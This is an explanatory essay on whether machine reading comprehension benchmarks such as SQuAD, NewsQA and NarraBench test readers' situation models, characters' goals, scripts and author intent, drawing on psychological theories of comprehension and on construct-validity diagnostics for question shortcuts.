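# Do machine reading benchmarks test understanding of goals, plans, scripts and author intent?

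## What is a situation model, and where do goals, scripts and author intent fit in?

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a text. Researchers use it to measure how well computer systems understand language, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Each item has a passage, which may run from a paragraph to a long document, a question about the passage, and a reference answer, often decided by a majority vote of paid online workers. Some benchmarks require the system to copy its answer from the passage, others offer a list of options, and others accept an answer in free wording. The score reflects how often the system's answers match the references. Designers commonly put the same questions to people and report a human score for comparison.

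How well such a score measures understanding depends on which questions the designers chose. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) repeats a 2013 definition by Christopher Burges of Microsoft Research, under which a machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers can answer, the machine can give an answer those speakers would accept. No benchmark asks every such question, and choosing among them well takes some account of what there is to understand in a text.

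Psychologists' account of comprehension centers on the situation model, the reader's connected representation of the situation a text describes, as distinct from a memory of the text. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) recount in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* that, before the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists took comprehension to be the storage and retrieval of the text itself. Two 1983 books changed that, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch.

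A 1972 memory experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks shows why the older view was inadequate. Participants heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Afterwards, they often mistook a sentence in which the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log, for the one they had heard. People who had heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake. The wording changes by one pronoun in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The scene can, because a fish that swims beneath turtles on a log also swims beneath the log, which is not the case when the turtles are beside it.

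### Words, propositions, situations

Sugawara and colleagues draw on the psychologist Kintsch's construction-integration model, which distinguishes three levels of representation. The surface structure is the words and syntax of the text. The textbase is the set of propositions the text states, with local links between them, such as when two propositions mention the same thing. A proposition is a single idea unit, such as "blood flows from the atria into the ventricles". The situation model joins those propositions into one picture and fills it out with what the reader already knows.

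Kintsch and Rawson's 2005 book chapter *Comprehension* illustrates the levels with two sentences from a lesson on the heart. The first explains that blood can flow from the atria (the upper chambers) into the ventricles (the lower chambers) through openings in the walls between them. The second explains that these openings are called valves because they open one way, like trapdoors. To form the textbase, a reader has to work out what "them" refers to and that the second sentence is about the same openings. A reader who has done this could repeat the passage and say it was about valves. The situation model is more like a diagram of a heart in two halves, each with an upper chamber, a lower chamber and a valve between them. Most of that diagram comes from earlier pages or prior knowledge. Kintsch and Rawson argue that a reader without the diagram could not draw correct inferences about how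 the heart works.

In the theory's first step, construction, the reader turns words into propositions, and these activate other propositions from memory, relevant or not, with no plan controlling which. Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, calls this activation promiscuous. In the second step, integration, propositions that fit together strengthen each other, and those that do not fit the wider context lose their activation.

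The arithmetic is simple. Kintsch (1988), in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension*, treats each proposition as a node with a level of activation and records the links between nodes in a table of strengths, positive for support and negative for conflict. A cycle of integration multiplies the list of activations by the table, sets negative results to zero, and rescales the remainder to sum to one:

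a(t+1) = N(W · a(t))

Here a is the list of activations, W the table and N the clipping and rescaling. The cycles repeat until the numbers stop moving.

A story about grocery shopping that contains the word "pay" might activate three nodes: knowledge of how shopping goes, "pay" in the sense of handing over money, and "pay" as in paying attention. In this example, with invented weights, each node supports itself with strength 1, shopping and the money sense support each other with strength 1, the two senses of "pay" inhibit each other with strength −0.5, and shopping has no link to attention. All three nodes start at 1. After one cycle their activations are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. In the second cycle the attention sense goes negative and is set to zero, and the other two then settle at 0.5 each. The money sense stays active because the shopping node supports it, without any rule selecting it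 in advance.

Theorists disagree about what belongs in the textbase. Kintsch and Rawson include the global organisation of a text, its topics and how they relate (the "macrostructure"). Sugawara and colleagues assign it to the situation model and keep only local links in the textbase. This difference affects how test questions are classified. The answer to "What is the main topic of this chapter?" depends on the whole text, but on the Kintsch and Rawson scheme a reader might answer it from headings and repeated words, without much of a situation model. Kintsch and Rawson treat the levels as kinds of information and do not claim that they are separate stores in the mind.

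### What readers keep track of

A theory of levels does not specify what a situation model contains. *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (Zwaan, Langston and Graesser, 1995) proposes an answer for simple stories, called the event-indexing model. The reader breaks a story into events, roughly one per verb, and tracks each event on five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causality and intentionality (the characters' goals). According to the event-indexing model, a new event is harder to integrate the more dimensions on which it differs from the situation model built so far.

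Zwaan and Radvansky give a short example in which a man called Peter takes a lift to the fifth floor to talk to his professor about a draft. The first sentence gives the reader a person, a building and a past time. The second introduces the professor and a goal, which the reader attributes to Peter because "he" can't refer to anyone else. Nothing signals a change of time or place, so the reader assumes both are the same as before. When Peter knocks and the professor looks up, the reader infers that the knock made the professor look up. If Peter stopped to chat with a fellow student on the way, his goal of seeing the professor would stay active in the reader's mind until he reached it or gave it up. Experiments support this last point. When researchers probe readers in the middle of a story, a character's unachieved goals come to mind more readily than achieved ones.

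The evidence for the model as a whole is good but limited. When experimenters asked readers which verbs from a story belonged together, the likelihood of grouping two verbs rose almost linearly with the number of headings their events shared, and each of the five headings contributed independently. In reading-time studies, a jump in time and a break in causation each slowed readers down, and the two delays added up. But the model counts links without describing them. As Zwaan and Radvansky themselves point out, it records that two events are causally connected, but not which caused which, or how one goal serves another. The headings also don't matter equally. They hold that causes and goals form the backbone of a story, while readers seem to build detailed spatial layouts mainly when told to.

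The list of five has changed a little on its way into computer science.

| Source | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Zwaan, Langston and Graesser | time, space, causality, intentionality, protagonist |
| Zwaan and Radvansky | time, space, causation, intentionality, protagonist |
| Sugawara and colleagues | time, space, causation, intentionality, objects |
| Dunietz and colleagues | spatial, temporal, causal, motivational |

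Sugawara and colleagues cite the 1998 review for their list, and "objects" probably comes from its section "Protagonists and Objects". Replacing protagonists with objects matters, though, because that section concludes that readers follow protagonists closely but follow objects only when the context gives them reason to.

The four-part list comes from Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, who use it as a template of understanding, a fixed set of question types for every story. They attribute four elements to the 1995 paper, but its abstract lists a fifth, the protagonist. They have no separate category for who did what to whom because they expect the questions about events and their order to capture most of it. That seems reasonable, since nobody can say what happened without saying who did it. All four lists include time,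 space, cause and motive, and Zwaan and Radvansky say they do not regard their set as exhaustive or fixed.

### Scripts, goals and plans

Some of a reader's background knowledge comes in ready-made packages. The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson named these while trying to build programs that could understand stories. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the terms "script" for knowledge of everyday situations and "plan" for general knowledge about novel ones. They developed both ideas in a 1977 book, and its restaurant example became the standard one.

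A script is stored knowledge of the usual events, order and roles in a familiar activity. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) sets out the restaurant script in full. The script has props (tables, a menu, food, a bill, money) and roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner). It starts with a customer who is hungry and has money. By the end, the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more. The script has four scenes, which are entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each scene is a sequence of small actions in which one makes the next possible.

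A script lets readers infer events that a story leaves out. Bower and colleagues give a three-line story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. The story never mentions that John ate, yet readers will say that he ate the lasagna and received a bill. Readers largely share this knowledge. When 33 Stanford students listed what people do in a restaurant, they produced 730 mentions of actions, and only four were of actions that no other student named. Scripts also distort memory. After reading stories built on scripts, people tended to confuse actions the story had stated with actions the script only implied.

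Zwaan and Radvansky treat a script as a type and a situation model as a token. The script covers restaurant visits in general, while the situation model represents one visit, on a certain day with certain people. Readers use scripts to build situation models. In the construction-integration model, a script is one of the nodes that the text activates, usually a strongly connected one, and it influences the outcome without determining it. Kintsch describes a simulation with an eight-sentence story about a woman who grows annoyed on a trip to the grocery store. The shopping script became the strongest element in the network, but the woman's annoyance, which is not part of that script, remained in the result.

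A goal is a state that a character wants to bring about, and a plan is the steps the character intends to take to reach it. Schank and Abelson add themes, the long-standing concerns that give rise to goals. Zwaan and Radvansky illustrate this scheme with someone who trains hard (plan) to win a marathon (goal) and so become a famous athlete (theme). Characters who follow a script also have goals, but the reader hardly needs to work them out. The restaurant script, for example, already implies that the customer is hungry. Readers have to do more to work out goals and plans when no script fits.

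Dunietz and colleagues reprint a story of this sort from a collection of English tests for Chinese students. A driver, Mr. Green, asks an old man at the roadside whether he knows the Sun Hotel. The old man offers to show him the way, gets in, and after twelve miles has him stop at a small house. It is the old man's house, and the hotel is nine miles back. The old man's goal is to get home, and his plan is to ride along as a guide instead of just giving directions. The story states neither, so the reader has to infer both from where the car stops and then reinterpret the old man's offer.

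### The author is not a character

Author intent is what the writer was trying to do or convey, and a reader can grasp it well or badly independently of the characters' goals. Mr. Green wants a bed for the night and the old man wants a lift, while the writer presumably wanted to amuse the reader with a trick revealed only at the end. "Why did the old man offer to show the way?" is a question about a character, while "Why do we learn whose house it is only after the car has stopped?" is a question about the writer.

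The psychological models mostly leave out this second kind of question. All five dimensions of the event-indexing model describe the world of the story, and "intentionality" there covers only the intentions of people in it, so a test could cover all five without testing author intent. Zwaan and Radvansky note that readers may keep thinking about a story and arrive at new interpretations, as centuries of literary and religious commentary show, but they set the matter aside and knew of no experiments on it in 1998. Dunietz and colleagues say that their four question types don't cover a story's message. Sugawara and colleagues define the situation-model level more broadly than the experiments support. Their description includes script knowledge, characters' goals and plans, themes, links to other media such as pictures, and what they call a meta perspective, which includes the author's intent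 and attitude.

### Three questions about a princess

Sugawara and colleagues illustrate what the levels mean for a test with a short passage from MCTest, a benchmark of fictional stories. In it, a princess climbs out of the window of a high tower and down the south wall while her mother is asleep. She wanders a good distance and finally enters a forest with no electric poles. The researchers write one question for each level.

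Their surface-structure question is "Who climbed out of the castle?" To answer it, the reader needs only the subject of the first sentence and a small inference that "castle" refers to the tower in the passage.

The textbase question is where the princess wandered after escaping, and the answer is the forest. A reader following the story has to connect "she" with the princess and understand that climbing out of a tower while her mother sleeps is escaping, a word the passage does not use. However, Sugawara and colleagues concede that a reader might find the answer just by looking for a place, since the question begins with "where". The forest is also the last place the passage mentions. A correct answer therefore does not show that the reader made the links between sentences that the item is meant to test. A cue that yields the right answer without the understanding a question is supposed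 to test is a shortcut.

The question for the situation model is what would happen if the mother were not sleeping. The correct option is that the princess would soon be caught, which no sentence in the passage states. The reader has to infer that the princess wants to get away, that the mother would stop her, and that the mother's sleep therefore makes the escape possible, and then imagine the scene with the mother awake. The item is multiple choice because a system could not copy this answer from the passage. But a test-taker who knows roughly how stories about princesses in towers go might pick the same option without reading the passage.

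Sugawara and colleagues say that most datasets available when they wrote "seem to struggle to target the situation model". Later they write, without the hedge, that existing datasets fail to fully assess the ability to create one. This is a position paper, and its evidence for that judgement is only indirect. Most of the studies they cite show that systems can answer questions from a single sentence or from superficial cues. This is good reason to doubt that the questions require a situation model, but it doesn't show how many questions in each dataset were written to require one.

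They use the levels to describe what a test should demand, and do not argue that reading systems should mimic human comprehension. A program would not fail the third princess question merely because it used a method no human uses. This is in slight tension with another of their requirements, that questions should check the intermediate steps of comprehension as well as the final answer. That requirement belongs to construct validity, the degree to which a score supports the claim that the test measured the intended ability. The two are compatible if "steps" means facts that a reader of the passage must establish, such as who escaped and from whom, by whatever method.

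## Why do most question-answering datasets ask about local facts?

Most question-answering datasets consist mainly of local questions, which a reader can answer from one sentence or a few neighbouring ones. Global questions, which require connecting distant parts of a text or using all of it, are much rarer. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who sampled questions and counted how many sentences a reader needs to answer each one.

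Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, measured how many sentences a reader needs to answer questions in SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), which holds over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They drew 50 questions at random and judged that the paragraph did not answer one of them. Of the other 49, 92% needed one sentence, 6% needed two, and 2% needed three or more. With so few questions, the true share needing one sentence could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%, but larger samples also show that most questions need only one. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), who introduced the dataset in *SQuAD*, labelled 192 questions and found that 13.6% required more than one sentence. That figure includes questions where the reader only had to work out what a pronoun referred to.

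Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) compared SQuAD with *NewsQA*, their own dataset of questions about CNN news articles, by sorting 1,000 questions from each according to the reasoning they required.

| Reasoning needed | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words in the question to words near the answer | 39.8% | 32.7% |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 34.3% | 27.0% |
| Inference from incomplete information | 8.6% | 13.2% |
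| Synthesis across several sentences | 11.9% | 20.7% |
| No answer, or no unique one | 5.4% | 6.4% |

When a question fit two kinds, they chose the harder one, so the table probably understates how many questions were easy. Even so, the first two rows make up 74% of SQuAD and 60% of NewsQA.

SQuAD paragraphs average only five sentences, so its questions could not depend on widely separated text. Min and colleagues therefore repeated their count on TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with Wikipedia articles averaging 488 sentences in all. Of the questions that could be answered from the articles, 95% needed only one or two sentences. About 64% needed one sentence and are clearly local. Most of the rest needed two, and these could be local or global because the researchers did not record how far apart the sentences were.

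They also tested DCN+, one of the best systems on SQuAD in 2018. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference, was 83.1 with whole paragraphs and 85.1 with only the sentence containing the answer. On NewsQA, where articles average 20 sentences, a simpler system improved more, from 63.8 to 75.5. Part of that gain is artificial, because the researchers used the reference answer to choose the sentence. A reader with the full article has to find the sentence first, which may take some understanding of the rest.

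These counts measure how much text a question needs, not how much thought. The third princess question, about what would happen if the mother were awake, needs very little of the passage, but the reader has to work out who wants what. The need for outside knowledge is also easy to miss. The one SQuAD question that Min and colleagues set aside as unanswerable asks which famous English Victorian author's papers a library holds. The passage names Charles Dickens, but the reader has to know that he fits that description.

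### Tests built on stories

One might expect stories to invite more global questions than the factual writing in SQuAD and NewsQA. Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments*, sorted existing story tests by how much of the text they require and which element of the story they target. They based the difference in scope on Kintsch's distinction between the local structure of a text and its global organisation. Their "local" can extend to a whole scene, so it is somewhat broader than a few neighbouring sentences. Their grid of examples has no entry for global tests of setting.

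| | Events | Characters | Setting | Functional structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Questions about whole books and films (NarrativeQA) | Guessing which character is speaking in a TV script | None | Summarising screenplays |
| Local | Relations between two events | Identifying characters in summaries | Finding place names | Finding a film's turning points |

Sang and colleagues found many tests of local understanding and only a few that required a global representation. They gave no count by scope, and the boundary between local and global is uncertain in their paper. Their grid puts turning points in the local row, but their later discussion describes existing tests of functional structure (the phases of a story, such as a complication and its resolution) as global. The imbalance between the grid's columns is easier to check, since 13 of the 22 entries in their list of popular datasets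 cover events and three cover setting.

### Fifty narrative tasks

Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) took a more systematic approach in *NarraBench*. Before looking at any benchmark, they drew on narratology, the study of how narratives work, to list what there is to understand in a story. Their basic definition of a narrative is someone telling someone else, in some situation and for some reason, that someone did something at some place and time and for some reason.

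They arranged these elements under four dimensions. Three come from the literary theorist Gérard Genette: story (what happened), discourse (how the text orders and paces it) and narration (who speaks, and from whose viewpoint). The fourth, situatedness, comes from David Herman and covers the real context in which someone tells the story. The dimensions divide into twelve features, such as agents, events, plot, time and style. The features divide further into aspects, such as a character's motivation or the order of events.

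To turn an aspect into a task, Hamilton and colleagues specified three things about the answer:

- **Scale** is local if the judgement concerns one point in the text and global if it concerns the whole narrative or a large part of it. They also define a middle scale for judgements about sequences, but their final list counts those as global.
- **Mode** is discrete for a single value such as a name, progressive for a series of values over the course of the story, and holistic for a full answer in ordinary language.
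- **Variance** is deterministic if there is one correct answer, consensus if answers vary around a clear central tendency, and perspectival if careful readers can reasonably give different answers.

The same aspect can produce more than one task. "Why is the character doing this right now?" is local and discrete, while "What motivates this character?" is global and progressive, and both are perspectival. Author intent appears once, as a global, holistic, perspectival task. The researchers kept the 50 combinations that they judged to be well founded in theory and important for understanding. Of these, 34 are global and 16 are local. Classified another way, 20 are deterministic, 11 consensus and 19 perspectival.

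They then collected 78 benchmarks that bear on narrative. Half had no freely available data, often because of dead links or copyright. For the other 39, they counted the criteria on which each benchmark differed from its closest task.

| Criteria that differ | Rating | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good | 10 |
| 1 | Decent | 14 |
| 2 | Poor | 10 |
| 3 | Bad (ignored) | 5 |

They write in the introduction that 32 of the 39 fail to align exactly, which leaves seven that do. But their tally has ten, and counting the individual entries in their full results also gives ten. Four of those ten benchmarks test the same task, putting events in order, so the ten cover seven tasks, which may explain the difference.

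Hamilton and colleagues estimate that existing benchmarks capture about 27% of narrative tasks well. They don't show the calculation, and 27% of fifty tasks is not a whole number. Seven tasks (14%) have a benchmark if only exact matches count. If a benchmark may differ on one criterion, fourteen do (28%), which is close to their estimate. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how closely a benchmark must match a task. It also gives every task the same weight, so knowing where a text was published counts as much as knowing what caused an event. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how much each category matters for comprehension.

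Some of the matches are also loose. The exact match for a story's author is a benchmark on attribution in scientific literature, and the exact match for its date is one on recalling when facts held true. The only candidate for setting tests whether models can work out where photographs were taken. Coverage would be lower without matches like these, but the 39 benchmarks without available data might fill some of the gaps.

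Events and perspective are nearly absent from the results. No benchmark in the final list covers what happened, what caused it, or the type of event sequence it belongs to (the taxonomy's closest category to a script). Two benchmarks test who is speaking, both with a poor rating, and none tests point of view. Sang and colleagues, by contrast, found more datasets on events than on anything else. The findings differ mostly because Hamilton and colleagues required ready-made code for testing any language model. The event datasets they found had annotations but no such code, so the main gap is in ready-to-run tests.

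In contrast to SQuAD, nearly all the benchmarks in the survey's final list are labelled "global", and half of those surveyed date from 2024 or 2025. Designers of recent story tests do seem to aim at the whole story. But the label describes the judgement a benchmark requires, and Hamilton and colleagues did not count how many sentences a system needs to make it. A question about the order of two events is global in their scheme even when one sentence states the order.

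Their own main criticism is that nearly all benchmarks accept only one right answer, although 19 of the fifty tasks call for a range of answers. They write that there are two exceptions, but their results table marks four.

Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2026) report the same headline figures in the conference version, published in March. New benchmarks have begun to address the gaps. *LitVISTA* (2026), published in July, tests whether models grasp the function of events in literary texts. Current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had trouble capturing function and structure together, even when given the correct location of each event. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) has systems decide which of two stories is more similar to a third instead of answering questions.

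It is debatable whether the field needs one broad benchmark. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) classify research by almost the same four dimensions, but they recommend separate measures for individual attributes of narrative over a single benchmark for narrative quality.

### Where the questions come from

The way designers collect questions explains much of the bias towards local facts. Four large datasets from 2015 and 2016 show the main methods.

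| Dataset | Who or what produced the questions | What they worked from | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Paid online workers | One Wikipedia paragraph | Words copied from the paragraph |
| NewsQA | Paid online workers | A headline and summary points | Words copied from the article |
| CNN/Daily Mail | A program | Summary points | A name deleted from a summary point |
| MS MARCO | Users of the Bing search engine | Their own need for information | Written by a person |

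The most common method is to pay people to write questions about a passage. Dunietz and colleagues argue that, without strong guidance, people tend to write simple questions that a system can answer from cues in the wording. SQuAD's workers saw one paragraph at a time and were asked to spend about four minutes on it and write up to five questions, which leaves 48 seconds per question, including reading time, if they wrote all five. The instructions encouraged hard questions and original wording, and the interface blocked copying and pasting. The advice on wording seems to have worked, since Rajpurkar and colleagues found some difference in vocabulary or syntax between the question and the answer sentence in every example they checked. But the on-screen instructions did not ask workers to connect one sentence with another, and few did.

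NewsQA's question writers had more help than Dunietz and colleagues describe. They never saw the article, so they could not rephrase a sentence from it. They worked from the headline and summary points, with examples of good and bad questions, and the researchers rejected questions that repeated too much of the summary. Other workers then looked for the answers. In NewsQA, 21% of questions needed several sentences, compared with 12% in SQuAD. Most of the others still needed only one, probably because people who read a headline want to know who was involved or where it happened, and news articles tend to state such things outright.

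Better instructions wouldn't help much with facts that seem too obvious to ask about. A worker who has just read that the princess climbed out of her tower and entered a forest is unlikely to ask whether she is still in the tower. A program that answered yes would have badly misunderstood the story, but a dataset of questions people find interesting would not reveal the error. Although Dunietz and colleagues cite earlier studies of this bias and do not measure it, it fits ordinary conversation, in which people seldom ask what they already know.

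Questions from search engines have the same gap. According to *Question Answering Survey* (2021), MS MARCO has about one million questions from Bing's logs and 8.8 million passages. People search for what they don't know, so they rarely ask about what everyone takes for granted. The dataset's builders also matched passages to the questions afterwards, and a question may have little to do with most of its passage. Dunietz and colleagues think common queries cover a text, if anything, less thoroughly than paid writers' questions do.

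Even exams that teachers write to test comprehension, such as the English exams for Chinese students that RACE draws on, can leave out basic knowledge about the world. An examiner can assume that the candidates are people, and has no reason to check that they know a person can't be in two places at once.

A program does not skip questions because they seem obvious, so automatic generation could in principle cover everything. Dunietz and colleagues grant this, but object that existing programs have not been given a sensible list of things to ask about. For CNN/Daily Mail, the program took the summary points published with about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles and deleted one name from a point, which the system being tested had to restore. This produced about 1.4 million questions. Every answer is the name of something, so no question can ask why an event happened. Trischler and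 colleagues cite a 2016 analysis showing that the task required only limited reasoning, and the best systems of that year nearly matched human performance.

### What the answer format leaves out

SQuAD and NewsQA require an answer that appears word for word in the passage. This format, called span extraction, rules out any question whose answer the text doesn't state. In the story about Mr. Green, an old man offers to show the way because he wants to get home, but a system can give that reason only if the story contains a suitable phrase. The format also rules out most questions about what would have happened otherwise or what the writer was trying to do. It therefore excludes much of the situation model, whatever questions people write.

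Rajpurkar and colleagues chose answers copied from the passage partly because such answers are "easier to evaluate than free-form answers". A program can compare two strings of words, but in 2016 a person had to judge a paragraph of explanation. Multiple-choice questions can have answers the passage doesn't state, but some clues in the options let a system find the answer by a shortcut.

There was also pressure to make datasets large, because the models of the time learned the task from the benchmark's own examples. MCTest, the source of the princess story, had 660 stories and 2,640 questions written to test comprehension. Rajpurkar and colleagues considered datasets of that size too small for training. They described SQuAD as almost a hundred times the size of MCTest, and a dataset can't realistically grow that large if each question takes an hour. This pressure has eased, since current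 language models learn mainly from general text and a test for them can be small.

Reading time still limits what designers can afford. SQuAD's workers earned nine dollars an hour, so at the suggested pace a paragraph cost 60 cents and a question as little as 12 cents. At 250 words a minute, a worker would need almost seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel, which would cost about 60 dollars at the same wage before any questions were written. Sang and colleagues say that good global questions about stories require workers to read and thoroughly understand a long text, so most question-answering datasets use short stories or short extracts. They name NarrativeQA as the only exception.

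*ConditionalQA* (2021) shows how much work it takes to go beyond local facts in documents that are not stories. Its answers can depend on conditions stated elsewhere in the document, so workers had to read each full document carefully. The researchers trained them one-on-one to select evidence, answers and conditions. Another group then removed irrelevant evidence and merged the answers. The finished dataset has 3,102 questions, about 3% as many as SQuAD.

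Designers could ask for summaries instead, since a good summary requires a grasp of the whole story. However, Sang and colleagues point out that it also requires skill at writing long texts, so a system that understood the story well enough might still write a poor summary.

### Difficulty in place of content

When the early questions proved easy, designers tried to write harder ones. Some of these required combining information from several sentences or documents, and others required arithmetic or common sense. Designers also added questions with no answer, and some removed any question that an existing system got right. Dunietz and colleagues compare this to training to be a sprinter by doing whichever exercises in the gym look hard.

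Dunietz and colleagues argue that designers of reading tests should first specify the content a system has to understand, and then write questions to cover it. In their view, a reading test is supposed to show whether a system is fit for some use. Easy questions are unsatisfactory because a system can answer them by matching words, and such a system is unfit for many uses. Harder questions help if they happen to cover what the use requires, but a question's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it does. For example, a legal aid tool that reads a client's account to decide whether a lawsuit may be worthwhile needs to know who did what, in what order and why. Some of those facts take several steps of inference and others take none, but the tool needs them all.

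NewsQA illustrates the approach they criticise. Trischler and colleagues measured a gap of 0.198 between human and machine F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and presented it as a sign that research on the dataset could make a good deal of progress. The gap showed that the questions were hard for 2016 systems, but it is much less clear what a system that closed the gap would have understood.

Hard questions are still useful, because a benchmark cannot rank systems that all answer nearly every question, and developers need to know which kinds of reasoning cause errors. Dunietz and colleagues accept hard questions for finding and fixing errors but not as the main measure of comprehension. A weakness in their own proposal is that different uses need different content. They respond by choosing stories, which appear in legal, medical and many other documents, and by taking the content from psychologists'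 research on what readers follow. The test therefore always covers causes and motives, but it neglects the author, as that research does. NarraBench starts from narratology and includes the author's intent, so the choice of theory largely determines which gaps a survey will find.

If Dunietz and colleagues are right, designers should not simply replace local questions with global ones. Answering "Where is the princess now?" may take only one sentence of the text, but a reader who gets it wrong has a faulty situation model. SQuAD's questions ask about whatever caught a worker's attention, and leave most of what a reader would need to know untested.

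### What local questions are good for

Many real uses only require looking things up. Dunietz and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that finds answers in product documentation, and accept that current tests may be adequate for uses like that. MS MARCO's queries are a fair sample of what people want from a search engine, and a system that answers them well is useful whether or not it could understand a long story. Min and colleagues used the locality of the questions to make their system faster. They built a component that picks out the few sentences a question needs and passes only those to the answering system, which made training up to 15 times faster and answering up to 13 times faster, with comparable accuracy.

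Local questions are also easier to score. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues had other workers answer the same questions, and the workers' answers matched the references with an F1 score of 86.8%. In NewsQA, at least two workers agreed on the answer to 86% of the questions. But exact matching can reject correct answers. Min and colleagues looked at 50 questions that DCN+ had failed under exact matching even when given the right sentence, and judged that 58% of its answers were correct but worded differently from the reference.

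Scoring is harder for NarraBench's global tasks. The unsolved problems that Hamilton and colleagues list include unstable LLM judges (language models used to score other models' answers) and uncertainty about how a set of reference answers should represent disagreement between readers. Nine of the 16 local tasks in their list have a single correct answer, compared with 11 of the 34 global ones, and four of those 11 concern only the author, date, medium or platform of publication. Designers who want a program to score every answer without dispute will therefore tend to choose local questions, even if they can afford to have someone read the whole book.

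## How can one tell whether a question needs more than local matching?

A question that seems to require a situation model may still be answerable by a shortcut. The question's wording is not enough to rule this out, because the shortcut may lie in the answer options, the layout of the passage or what the system already knows. Researchers have therefore developed diagnostics that remove or change part of an item and check how this affects the answer.

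### What a score is supposed to mean

Educational testers faced this problem long before computers took reading tests. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes validity as a judgement about how well the evidence supports an interpretation of a score. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation, not the test, so a high score on SQuAD may be good evidence that a system can find facts in a paragraph but poor evidence that it can follow a story.

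Messick names two main threats to a test's validity. The test may leave out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure, as SQuAD leaves out most questions about motives, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant to that ability. Irrelevant factors can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge uses difficult language, or too easy, as when stray clues let people answer without the ability. Shortcuts in reading benchmarks are clues of this kind.

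Messick distinguishes six aspects of construct validity, and the 2021 position paper by Sugawara and colleagues applies them to reading benchmarks.

| Aspect | What it asks of a reading benchmark |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the skills of comprehension in a representative way? |
| Substantive | Do test-takers reach their answers by the intended process? |
| Structural | Does the scoring reflect the parts of the ability, or only overall accuracy? |
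| Generalizability | Are the reference answers reliable, and do the findings hold on other datasets and models? |
| External | Do the scores relate to other measures as theory predicts? |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the scores, including any unfairness or unsafe behaviour? |

For the substantive aspect, Messick wants evidence of how people answer a question, not only an expert's opinion that the question looks right. This evidence can come from people thinking aloud as they work, their eye movements, or the time they take on each part of a task. Sugawara and colleagues consider this aspect the most important for reading, because comprehension involves many steps that an answer does not reveal.

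The systems of the 2010s produced little more than an answer, so researchers either made the intended process impossible or made the shortcut fail, then checked whether the system still answered correctly.

### Leaving out the passage or the question

The simplest diagnostic is a partial-input baseline, which gives a system only the question or only the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, built such baselines for five benchmarks. They made the question useless by assigning questions at random while keeping each passage with its correct answer. They made the passage useless by randomising it or, where a system had to pick its answer from the passage, by scattering the possible answers through random words.

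| Benchmark | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs (a simpler system) | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Each item in the Children's Book Test has 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, then a 21st with one word missing and ten words to choose from. When the missing word was a verb, one system did slightly better without the 20 sentences than with them. In another comparison, a system that saw only the last of the 20 sentences scored about as well as it did with the whole passage on three of the four types of missing word. Systems could therefore get most of their marks without following the story.

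Partial-input baselines did less well on CNN, probably because its builders had replaced names with neutral labels. Who-did-What kept real names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that systems memorised facts about the people. The baselines did worst on SQuAD, which Kaushik and Lipton call unusually carefully designed. Yet Min and colleagues found that most SQuAD questions need only one sentence. A partial-input baseline can detect questions that need no passage, but it cannot distinguish questions that need one sentence from those that need the whole story.

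### First words and similar sentences

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, searched twelve datasets for questions that can be answered from one sentence, using two methods. The first was to show a system only the opening words of the question. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. Given just the word "When", the system still answered "November 2014", the only date in the passage. The second was to check whether the sentence that shares the most words with the question contains the answer. In SQuAD it did for 76% of questions.

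One study called a question hard if a reading system scored zero when given only the question's first two words, and the answer was not in the passage sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard by this rule, and the system's F1 score fell from 77.2 on the full set to 45.2 on those. On NewsQA, 30% were hard, and the score fell from 56.4 to 40.9.

The results for multiple-choice tests are harder to interpret. On MCTest, accuracy fell from 34.3% to 4.3%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. This is largely because the selection rule picks questions that the system got wrong when it saw only two of their words. A system that makes little use of the remaining words will tend to repeat the same wrong guess.

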